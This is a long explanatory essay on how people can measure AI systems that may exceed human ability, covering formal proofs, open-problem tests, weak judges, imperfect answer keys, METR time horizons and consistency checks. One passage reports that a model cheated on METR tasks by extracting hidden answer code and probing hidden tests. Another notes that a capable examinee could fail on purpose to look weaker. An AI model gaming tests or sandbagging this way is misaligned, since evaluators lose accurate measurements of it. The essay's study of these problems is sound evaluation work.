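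Suppose a machine that always stops at its first opportunity plays two games against a trusting person, and each goes first once. The machine earns 5 dollars in total and the person earns 1. Two people who both wait until turn nine would earn 18 dollars each over two games. The machine beats its opponent but earns much less than ordinary people do with each other, so it is hard to say whether it plays very well or badly.

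Ismail defines a superhuman machine as one that outperforms people in at least one game, is never outperformed, and never plays worse than the average human in the judgement of experts. He proves that no machine can meet this standard if its human opponent can read its program and respond perfectly, while the machine can't predict the human. For example, a person who knows the machine will stop on turn seven can win by stopping on turn six. But that person wins by having better information, which doesn't show that people are better players. Ismail accepts that a superhuman machine may exist if people can't read its program.

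### Proofs that nobody has read

Checking a proof is often easier than finding one, and a computer can do the checking. Mathematicians can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel needs to understand only the statement of the theorem, including the definitions it uses.

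On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Instead of a conventional paper, he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading them at one line per second would take a person more than six months without sleep. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

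The formal statement still has to mean what people think it means. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a problem that depended on the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. No proof checker could determine which meaning was intended.

A dishonest system could also prove a theorem that only resembles the right one, redefine a term so that the claim becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a program called Comparator. It requires the submitted statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

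A Lean certificate also covers only the Lean proof, even if a readable paper comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids, with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the Lean proof establishes the theorem, someone reading the paper to learn why it is true could be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

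### Problems that nobody had solved

Solving an open problem can show that a machine has done something no human has done before. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most difficult and interesting. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. To succeed, a system must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof.

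Some other tests require an object that a program can check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. These tests are one-sided, since the object may not exist. One such test's creators estimate that 10 to 40% of its problems can't be solved in the required form, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Allowing disproofs largely avoids this difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. With a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Luck can't easily explain all of these successes, since Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four.

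The failures are harder to interpret, because a system might find the right argument but be unable to write it in Lean, which can be a huge task. When another OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's conjectures, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. Astra's five solutions therefore give only a lower bound on its mathematical ability.

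These results are also hard to compare with human ability. No human had solved these problems, but that doesn't prove no human could, and Epoch didn't test mathematicians on the same budget. Bloom has criticised earlier uses of Erdős problems to measure AI progress because many of the ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He considers a few of the others real breakthroughs.

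The Riemann Hypothesis is stronger evidence, because so many people had tried to prove it. Even so, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a proof without AI. According to Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Masullo's 940-page manuscript is far from ready and, by his own account, has problems. If Masullo can repair it, then one person could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and Claude may have added mostly speed.

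### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts the model had written. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used roughly three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release. OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63% of them and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

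About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. The company also revised 14 more. A machine that can settle questions no human could may still make such errors, so each proof needs checking even if the machine has been right elsewhere.

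Outside confirmation has been slow. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found a Lean proof for only one of the 30 manuscripts he looked at in his own area. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's test had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release, though Epoch AI counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

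The best-known manuscripts are about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose positions govern how prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8, and another contains a claimed proof that none has a real part above 11/12. The 7/8 result has a Lean proof that someone outside OpenAI has also checked, and Leech and colleagues note that its statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Norton (2026) reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that the mathematician Alexander Dunn believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but Norton found no completed journal review of either manuscript by 29 October.

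Alpöge's proof has since established both conclusions about the zeta function, because a zero whose real part is 1/2 can't have a real part above 7/8. The proof doesn't show whether the argument in the 11/12 manuscript is valid.

### Letting the machine set the exam

If people run out of hard questions with known answers, an AI system could write new ones. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes having a system write an exam that human experts can't answer, even with existing tools. The system must have the answers, and people must be able to verify them easily once they see them. The author thinks any system that can do this would obviously be a superintelligence.

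The original proposal had a loophole. A system could multiply two very large primes and ask people to factor the product. It would know the answer only because it chose the primes, like the child earlier who could "factor" 8051. The author later added a rule that the system must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key. A commenter suggested giving the problem to another AI or to a new copy of the same one, which would be a practical way to enforce the rule.

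Two models that tried the exam relied on such tricks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzle was to find a 20-word sentence from its initials, its Scrabble score and the sum of its character codes. The model's answer has the right initials and Scrabble score, but the sum is off by 32 because the model treated a capital letter as lower case. Opus 4.6's puzzle was to find the rule behind ten words. While working out its answer, the model wrote that the first word broke the rule and that it couldn't be trusted as its own answer key.

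The commenter also proposed factoring a 2,048-bit number, which no publicly known system can do. A program that could do it reliably would be superhuman at factoring but might be useless at everything else. The exam would have to cover many unrelated tasks to show the general superiority its author hopes it would.

Aliman's *Acentric Intelligence* would require a machine to produce new and better explanations of the world, repeatedly and faster than human civilisation as a whole can. Willing people would do the judging instead of an automated test. Aliman predicts that no algorithm will ever pass.

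Explanations are harder to judge than factors. Aliman's criteria include making more testable predictions, which people could check against experiments, but also boldness and aesthetic appeal. If people must understand an explanation to judge it, the test could miss a mind whose best explanations are too long or too strange for us. She also requires an explanation of how the algorithm was built and why it can do such work. That would help people trust the machine, but it seems unnecessary for comparing results, since Kasparov became world chess champion without having to explain how his brain worked.

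### Results that come later

Some tasks, such as forecasting, have clear results that arrive only after a delay. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen, so people have to judge many forecasts together. One common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

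Suppose events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time. A machine always forecasts 80% and a human expert always forecasts 70%. On average, the machine's Brier score will be 0.16 and the expert's 0.17, where lower is better. Luck will outweigh that difference on any single question, and the expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 250 independent questions. An answer could come quickly if each question resolves within a month, but if each takes fifty years, the people who asked will probably never learn which forecaster was better. 250 questions about one election would not be enough, because their outcomes depend on one another.

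Comparing how often rare events happen also takes a lot of data. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a fleet of driverless cars goes 100 million miles without one, that is weak evidence that the fleet is safer, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do the same 37% of the time. After 300 million miles, that chance falls to 5%. Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles, but the result may differ from the one for fatal crashes. The cars and the people also need to have driven on similar roads in similar weather.

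Manheim thinks driverless cars are already superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers, but he doubts we would know if they were far better still. The cars obey the speed limit, so nobody sees whether they would remain safer than humans at much higher speeds. Accident counts also may not distinguish a car that avoids other drivers' mistakes from one that doesn't. A prevented crash leaves no record unless somebody reconstructs it from the car's sensor data.

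In medicine, acting on a machine's advice can destroy the evidence for it. Suppose a machine flags possible cancer in a hundred scans that look clear to doctors, and they treat all the patients immediately. If none of the patients develops cancer, the treatment may have worked, or they may never have had it. Doctors could learn more by withholding the warnings for a year, then comparing how many flagged and unflagged patients fell ill, but few patients would want their warnings withheld. A biopsy might settle some cases sooner.

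Manheim worries more about treatments. If a machine recommends a drug that doctors wrongly believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, and the better outcome will never occur. A randomised trial could reveal it by giving half the patients the machine's choice and half the doctors' choice. But someone would first have to approve giving patients a drug that experts consider dangerous. Even a successful trial would show only that the machine's choices were better on average, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment.

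### When results are enough

Results can settle a comparison without anyone following the reasoning if people can observe them, can attribute them to the system, and agree that they count as success.

A result is observable only to people who have access to it. In October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The proof may be correct, but people outside the committee couldn't yet learn much about the model from it.

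People can credit a result to the wrong source even when it is public and correct. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website listed the problems as open. Finding those papers was useful, but it is evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at solving open problems.

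Human help raises the same difficulty. Alpöge says that he guided the work on the Riemann Hypothesis to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The certificate proves the theorem but doesn't show how much each of them contributed. It does at least show that a mathematician working with Claude could prove something that mathematicians without it had not. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. A proof is correct however many attempts failed before it, but nobody can tell how often the system succeeds unless companies also report the failures.

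People also have to agree on what counts as success, preferably before they see the result. Chess players agree about checkmate, and mathematicians largely agree about what makes a proof valid. In the centipede game, one observer may judge players by whether they beat their opponent and another by how much money they earn, and more games won't resolve the disagreement.

Success at one task may also be weak evidence of ability at others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

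## What can a weaker judge or a human answer key measure?

Many tasks have no built-in score and no program that can check the answers, so someone has to judge a system's answers or compare them with answers that people wrote in advance. Both methods work well when the people know more than the system. If the system knows more, it may get no credit for the difference and can even lose marks.

### What a judge can't tell apart

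*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents a mathematical theory of what a judge can learn from a system's answers. The theory describes a judge by which inputs she can't tell apart and so has to treat the same way. An input could be an essay, a chess position or a medical scan. The theory describes the system she is examining in the same terms.

In what Mahran calls the echo test, a judge sends the examinee a number and asks for the same number back. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0 to 7, and the judge can't tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, 4 from 5, or 6 from 7. She accepts any reply that looks to her like the number she sent, so if she sends 0, she will accept 0 or 1.

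One examinee can tell only whether a number is between 0 and 3 or between 4 and 7. It can't tell 0 from 2, so it has to give the same reply to both. But no reply looks like both 0 and 2 to the judge, so the examinee must fail on at least one of them, however clever it is in other ways.

Another examinee can tell all eight numbers apart. It can still answer both 0 and 1 with 0, both 2 and 3 with 2, and so on, as an examinee that can distinguish only the four pairs might. The judge will pass both examinees and won't be able to tell them apart. Even if the sharper examinee answers 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, she won't notice, because 0 and 1 look the same to her.

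A pass on the echo test therefore shows that the examinee can tell apart everything the judge can, but not whether it can tell apart anything more. Mahran proves that no test the judge can mark from what she perceives, however hard its questions, will reveal more about what the examinee can tell apart than a pass on the echo test does.

A failure also doesn't prove that the examinee is less capable than the judge. Suppose a third examinee confuses 0 with 2 but recognises every other number. It fails, even though it can distinguish seven groups and the judge only four. Mahran expects this to be usual for agents of different design, with each noticing things the other misses. A more capable examinee can also fail on purpose, and if it exactly imitates a weaker one, no test of its answers will reveal the difference.

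Telling inputs apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A doctor who can't tell two diseases apart will treat at least one of them wrongly if no single treatment works for both. Even a doctor who can tell them apart may not know how to treat either. A photocopier would pass any judge's echo test because it returns every page it gets, but it can't give medical advice.

Mahran makes strong assumptions. He assumes that each reply depends only on how the current question looks to the examinee, which remembers nothing from earlier questions, and that two inputs look either identical or different to it, with nothing in between. The judge also has to try both inputs in a pair that the examinee confuses. That is easy with eight numbers, but nobody could send every possible essay, so in practice even the floor is uncertain.

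Guessing is a smaller problem. An examinee that can't tell 0 from 2 could toss a coin to decide which to send back, but it would get both right only a quarter of the time. If the judge sent each number ten times, the examinee would get all twenty right less than once in a million attempts.

### How to sharpen a judge

The theory somewhat supports the idea that we can't measure minds above our own level, but it doesn't imply that our level is fixed. Mahran lets us count a system's tools as part of the system, and we can do the same for a judge. With a thermometer, most people can tell water at 60°C from water at 61°C, which they can't do by touch. When two proofs look equally plausible to a mathematician, a proof checker can show her that one of them is wrong. A beginner at chess who can't tell which of two moves is better can have two strong programs play on many times from the position after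 each move and see which move wins more often.

Judges can also work together. Suppose a second judge can only tell odd numbers from even ones. She distinguishes fewer groups than the first, who sees four pairs, but together they can identify all eight numbers, because the first recognises the pair and the second knows which member it is. An examinee that sees only the four pairs would now fail. If the second judge could only tell which half a number was in, she would add nothing, because the first can already tell that.

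Additional judges therefore help only to the extent that their blind spots differ. Mahran points out that asking one AI model for its verdict several times adds no such difference, and that asking several similar models adds little. A panel of people from different professions might notice far more than any one of them, so it can establish a higher minimum for the examinee's ability. It still can't establish a maximum, because the examinee might notice things the whole panel misses.

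### Losing marks for correct answers

If two cases look the same to a judge but need different answers, she will mark at least one wrongly. This happens in Manheim's example, where the doctors' answer key says "clear" both for a healthy scan and for one with a cancer they can't see.

Suppose the key covers 1,000 scans, of which 50 show cancers that doctors can see and another 10 contain cancers that they can't. A machine that flags only the 50 will score 100%. A machine that flags all 60 scans with cancer and no others will score 99%, because the key counts ten of its correct findings as false alarms. Manheim worries that people would conclude that the second machine was worse.

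The ten patients' later illness could reveal the mistake, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check. That seems too pessimistic, since a company that wanted to sell the machine would have a strong reason to check. Correcting the answer key would be harder if the disease took thirty years to appear.

The same thing can happen on any test with an imperfect key. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the key is correct on 900 of them. A system answers 980 correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the key's. A human answers 900 correctly, but he had a similar education to the people who wrote the key, so he shares 60 of its 100 mistakes.

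| | Correct answers | Answers that match the key |
|---|---|---|
| System | 980 | 884 |
| Human | 900 | 920 |

The system and the key are both right on 882 questions (98% of 900) and both wrong on 2, so they agree on 88.4%. The human and the key are both right on 860 questions and both wrong on 60, so they agree on 92%. The system makes a fifth as many mistakes as the human but scores lower.

A perfect system would score exactly 90% on this test. Anyone who scores higher must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. A model that scored 97% would have answered at least 70 questions wrong.

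If you know how reliable the key is, you can work out the range of accuracy consistent with a score. With this key, a score of 92% could mean that 82% to 98% of the answers are right, and a score of 88.4% could mean that 78.4% to 98.4% are. The ranges overlap so much that you can't tell from the scores alone who did better. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates best and worst cases in a similar way for diagnostic models, using an answer key written by a language model.

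*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that one human label per answer is generally not enough to determine a system's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the answer key is. Researchers need further assumptions, several labels for each answer, or experts to settle the disagreements.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how the choice of answer key can affect a study's conclusion. People who labelled medical images without AI help were right 60.4% of the time according to the original key, but 78.4% of the time according to an independent radiologist standard. Part of the rise occurred because the images were less evenly split between answers under the radiologist standard, so always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.8% instead of 50%. Under the original key, AI help seemed to make people much more accurate, while the radiologist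 standard led to a materially different conclusion.

An uncertain answer key can also reverse the ranking of two models. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) compared medical models on cases where the certainty of the correct label varied. When certainty fell to about 60%, the weaker of two models scored higher on average than the stronger one.

### Certifying a model without the right answers

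Researchers can sometimes show that a model is better than people without knowing any of the correct answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes a method for tasks where each item belongs in one of several categories. The method calculates an upper limit on the average person's accuracy from how often people agree with one another, and a lower limit on the model's accuracy from how often the model agrees with people. If the model's lower limit is above the average person's upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average person.

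The ceiling exists because two people who are both right must agree. Suppose every person has the same accuracy *p*. If their successes were independent, any two people would both be right on a share *p*² of the items. Xu and colleagues assume that successes tend to coincide, since some items are easy for everyone, so the share is at least *p*². If people agree on 81% of the items, *p*² can't be more than 0.81, so *p* can't be more than 0.9.

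For *K* people of differing accuracy, the ceiling on their average accuracy is

U = √( (1/K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*i* and *j* agree) )

where the sums run over all the people, including each person paired with himself. Since everyone always agrees with himself, this formula gives too high a ceiling when there are only a few people. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a version that leaves out those pairs. It is tighter, but they prove only that the two versions converge as the number of people grows.

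The floor is the share of items on which the model agrees with the majority of the people. Ordinary test scores measure the same thing, so Xu and colleagues are in effect explaining when an ordinary score does not overstate the model's accuracy. This holds if, on the items the majority gets wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. The model then gets credit for shared mistakes no more often than it misses credit for correct answers.

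The human in the yes-or-no example breaks this condition because, when the key is wrong, he gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one only 40%. The method would certify that he is right at least 92% of the time, although the true figure is 90%. The system satisfies the condition and is right 98% of the time, but the method guarantees only that it is right at least 88.4% of the time. If people typically agree with each other on 92% of the questions, the human ceiling is about 96%, so the system would get no certificate. The test is one-sided, since a certificate is good evidence if the assumptions hold, but the lack of one is not evidence either way.

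Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. For each task, they generated 100 images of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and asked ten online workers which colour or which shape was most common. The workers were right about 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes. Both assumptions held. For example, when most of the workers chose the wrong shape, the better of two models was right about 90% of the time. The method needed labels from more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes to certify that this model was better than the average worker.

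They then applied the method to published results on real language tasks, where nobody knows the true answers.

| Task | Human ceiling (guaranteed) | Human ceiling (tighter) | Floor for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting film reviews into five grades | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Sorting film reviews into positive and negative | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

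On the second and third tasks, the best model's lower bound is above both upper bounds. These models date from 2020, so some machines may have been better than the average annotator at such tasks for years. The baseline is modest because the method doesn't compare the model with experts or the best annotator.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues allow for luck in the choice of test items and report 99.99% confidence for the sentence task but only 62% for the positive and negative reviews. Both figures use the tighter ceiling. With the guaranteed ceiling, the same formula gives about 70% for the sentence task and zero for the reviews.

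The assumption about shared mistakes is a more serious problem. Developers trained these models on labels from the same sort of people who supplied the key, so the models may well have learned those people's mistakes. Xu and colleagues could not check this on the real tasks, and they recommend collecting a few true answers before using the method. In the version published in 2023, they also warn that the assumptions may fail if annotators collude.

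A model trained on human answers can avoid some of their mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which a simple formula that imitated experts' predictions was more accurate than the experts, probably because it repeated their usual rule without their occasional lapses. If a doctor misreads scans only when she is tired, a model trained on thousands of her readings may learn to read them as she does when rested. But if she always mistakes one disease for another, the model will learn to do that too.

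*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) relies on people who know even less. It considers multiple-choice questions that are too broad for any one expert, although each specialist can rule out the option in her own field. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, and a heart specialist can say only that it isn't the heart. If a system's diagnosis is wrong, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong options, there is a one in three chance that she ruled out the system's choice. So if specialists reject 5% of the system's diagnoses, we can estimate that about 15% are wrong. This measures accuracy even if nobody can make the diagnosis, but it relies on the specialists being right about their own fields.

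### Tests that run out

A test with a correct answer key can still fail to distinguish between very high levels of ability. IQ tests usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so only about one person in 30,000 should score above 160. If the makers try out a test on 2,000 people, the group probably won't include anyone that able, so they can't find out whether their hardest questions separate the 160s from the 170s. A person who answers every question correctly gets the top score, and a vastly more intelligent machine would get the same score.

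Manheim makes a similar point about contests in mathematics and programming, where the best humans and AI systems can both score perfectly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on a difficult mathematics test and 100% on one in computer security, as well as the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A better model could score almost no higher on these tests, and the scores cover only what is on them. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize cautioned that a near-perfect score on its closed puzzles doesn't prove general intelligence.

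METR tries to avoid a fixed top score by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

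To locate that point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, but it had few long ones. According to a January 2026 METR post, the suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. Only five took 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With five tasks, one lucky success changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Mid-length tasks could also be scarce. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.

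The human times are uncertain as well. Suppose a task should take five hours, but the person who tried it got stuck and took twenty. A model that solves it will get credit for a twenty-hour task. In March 2026 METR wrote that such noise probably inflates the horizons of the most capable models. One correction would cut their 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

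Cheating can make a measurement even less certain. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR said the result depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved the tasks honestly, counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and throwing them out leaves fewer long tasks to measure with.

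The 16-hour limit applied to one set of tasks, and people can write longer ones. On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

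If that rate continued, in under two years models would reach tasks that take a person a working year. To measure directly how long such tasks take, evaluators would have to pay several experts for a year each, and by the time the experts finished, models would have progressed to longer tasks. Evaluators can estimate the times instead, but the horizon then depends partly on their guesses.

A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. In January 2026 METR reported that horizons were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

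Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which tend to be tidier than real work. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show models doing much worse on real research tasks than the charts predict. If he is right, a test may have a ceiling for easily marked tasks and still overstate what a model can do on other tasks.

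METR's new suite includes some tasks that need human judges. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the tests useful. The employees might fail to recognise a brilliant test, but they are well placed to know whether they find a test useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. That result is harder to interpret, because philosophers often disagree. If human philosophers set the correct scores, a model with better judgement could lose marks in the same way as the machine that found the invisible cancers.

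### Mistakes in well-known tests

Even tests with definite answers can have many mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems with automated tests that check whether a model's solution works. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

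That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. A programmer who solved all 500 correctly might therefore score only 84%. A model could score higher if it had already seen what the faulty tests required. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so high scores could reflect memory as well as skill. OpenAI mainly checked problems that models were failing, so the audit would probably have missed tests that accept wrong solutions.

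FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, also contained errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a corrected version, published in June 2026, fixed errors in 42% of all the problems. Before the correction, a superhuman mathematician could have given a correct answer and been marked wrong.

OpenAI's figure of 98% for Astra on the hardest tier comes from the corrected version. A high score here is more informative than on a test of yes-or-no questions, where two people who guess agree half the time. If the answer to a problem is a ten-digit number, a model and a mathematician who work independently are very unlikely to reach the same wrong number through different mistakes. Unless the model had seen the answers or repeated the mathematician's mistake, their agreement is good evidence that both are right.

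## Can contradictions or criticism expose errors in answers nobody can check?

People can catch some of a system's mistakes without a reliable answer key by comparing its answers with one another. For example, the village fair visitor's two guesses about the beans couldn't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this idea to test systems that may be better than their testers.

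A consistency check relies on a rule that any set of correct answers must obey. A team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though we don't know which, and both may be wrong.

More formally, the tester needs a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers, such that if *P* holds between the questions, *Q* must hold between their correct answers. She has to understand both relations but doesn't need to know any of the correct answers. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing, an older way to test software by checking whether a program's outputs on several runs are consistent with one another.

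### Chess programs that contradict themselves

Fluri and colleagues started with chess because chess programs are already superhuman. One of these programs, Leela Chess Zero, scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Some changes to a position shouldn't affect this score, such as giving White's position to Black and Black's to White, or playing the only legal move.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
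|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

The small differences are weak evidence of error. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a score of 0.3 is only an estimate. The large differences expose real blunders. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

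Such contradictions are rare in a strong program, so finding them can take a lot of searching. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for contradictory positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

Leela would still beat any grandmaster despite these errors, and grandmasters blunder too. A contradiction proves that a system made an error, but it doesn't prove that the system isn't superhuman.

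### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of cases. Describing the same event in different words changed its forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. It also made some impossible predictions, such as a sports record that gets worse over time.

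GPT-4 seemed to do much worse on Bayes' rule, which requires that

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

since both sides equal the chance that A and B both happen. It had "strong" violations in 59% of cases. But for this rule the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to count as strong. The 59% therefore isn't comparable with the 11%.

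Reducing one kind of contradiction didn't reduce the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell from 11% to 3%, but violations for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17%.

The legal tests used a weaker rule. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks a suspect should have a better chance because he committed another felony. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions based on the records of 1,560 suspects, and on versions altered to make each record better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to the version with a worse record. In another test, a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Half of its "no violation" predictions reversed when the fact it relied on most was reworded.

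A rule can also be faulty. If rewording a question slightly changes its meaning, two different answers may both be right. The researchers checked the rewordings by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some changes in meaning.

### Newer forecasting models

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because they give a result immediately, while the events may be decades away. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions by how much money a bettor could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, and for each candidate will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that candidate wins. A bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.20 and, since only one candidate can win, will never pay out more than $1.

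*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti makes this an exact test. A set of probabilities allows a bettor a guaranteed profit if and only if it breaks the laws of probability. So if no combination of bets guarantees a profit, the forecasts will pass every other test of probabilistic consistency.

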